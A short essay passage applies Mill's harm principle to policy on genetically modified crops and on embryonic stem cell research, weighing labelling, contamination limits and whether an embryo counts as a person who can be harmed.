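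GM crops need different rules for eating and for planting. Labels are enough for people who want to avoid the food. Planting can affect a neighbour's field, so voters may reasonably limit contamination, with stricter limits for oilseed rape than for maize. Anyone who demands zero contamination should have to defend that openly as a ban on GM oilseed rape.

Embryonic stem cell research is the hardest case because people disagree about whether it imposes risk on others. Mill's principle forbids harm to others but does not settle whether a five-day embryo counts as one of them. If it does, the approval of the 59% of Americans who find the research acceptable cannot justify it. If it does not, a majority that objected would have only its disapproval to rely on, which Mill does not accept as grounds for a ban. Mill also warned people against any principle they would resent if others applied it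 to them. An opponent of the research can accept that warning and reply that they would gladly live under a rule against killing.
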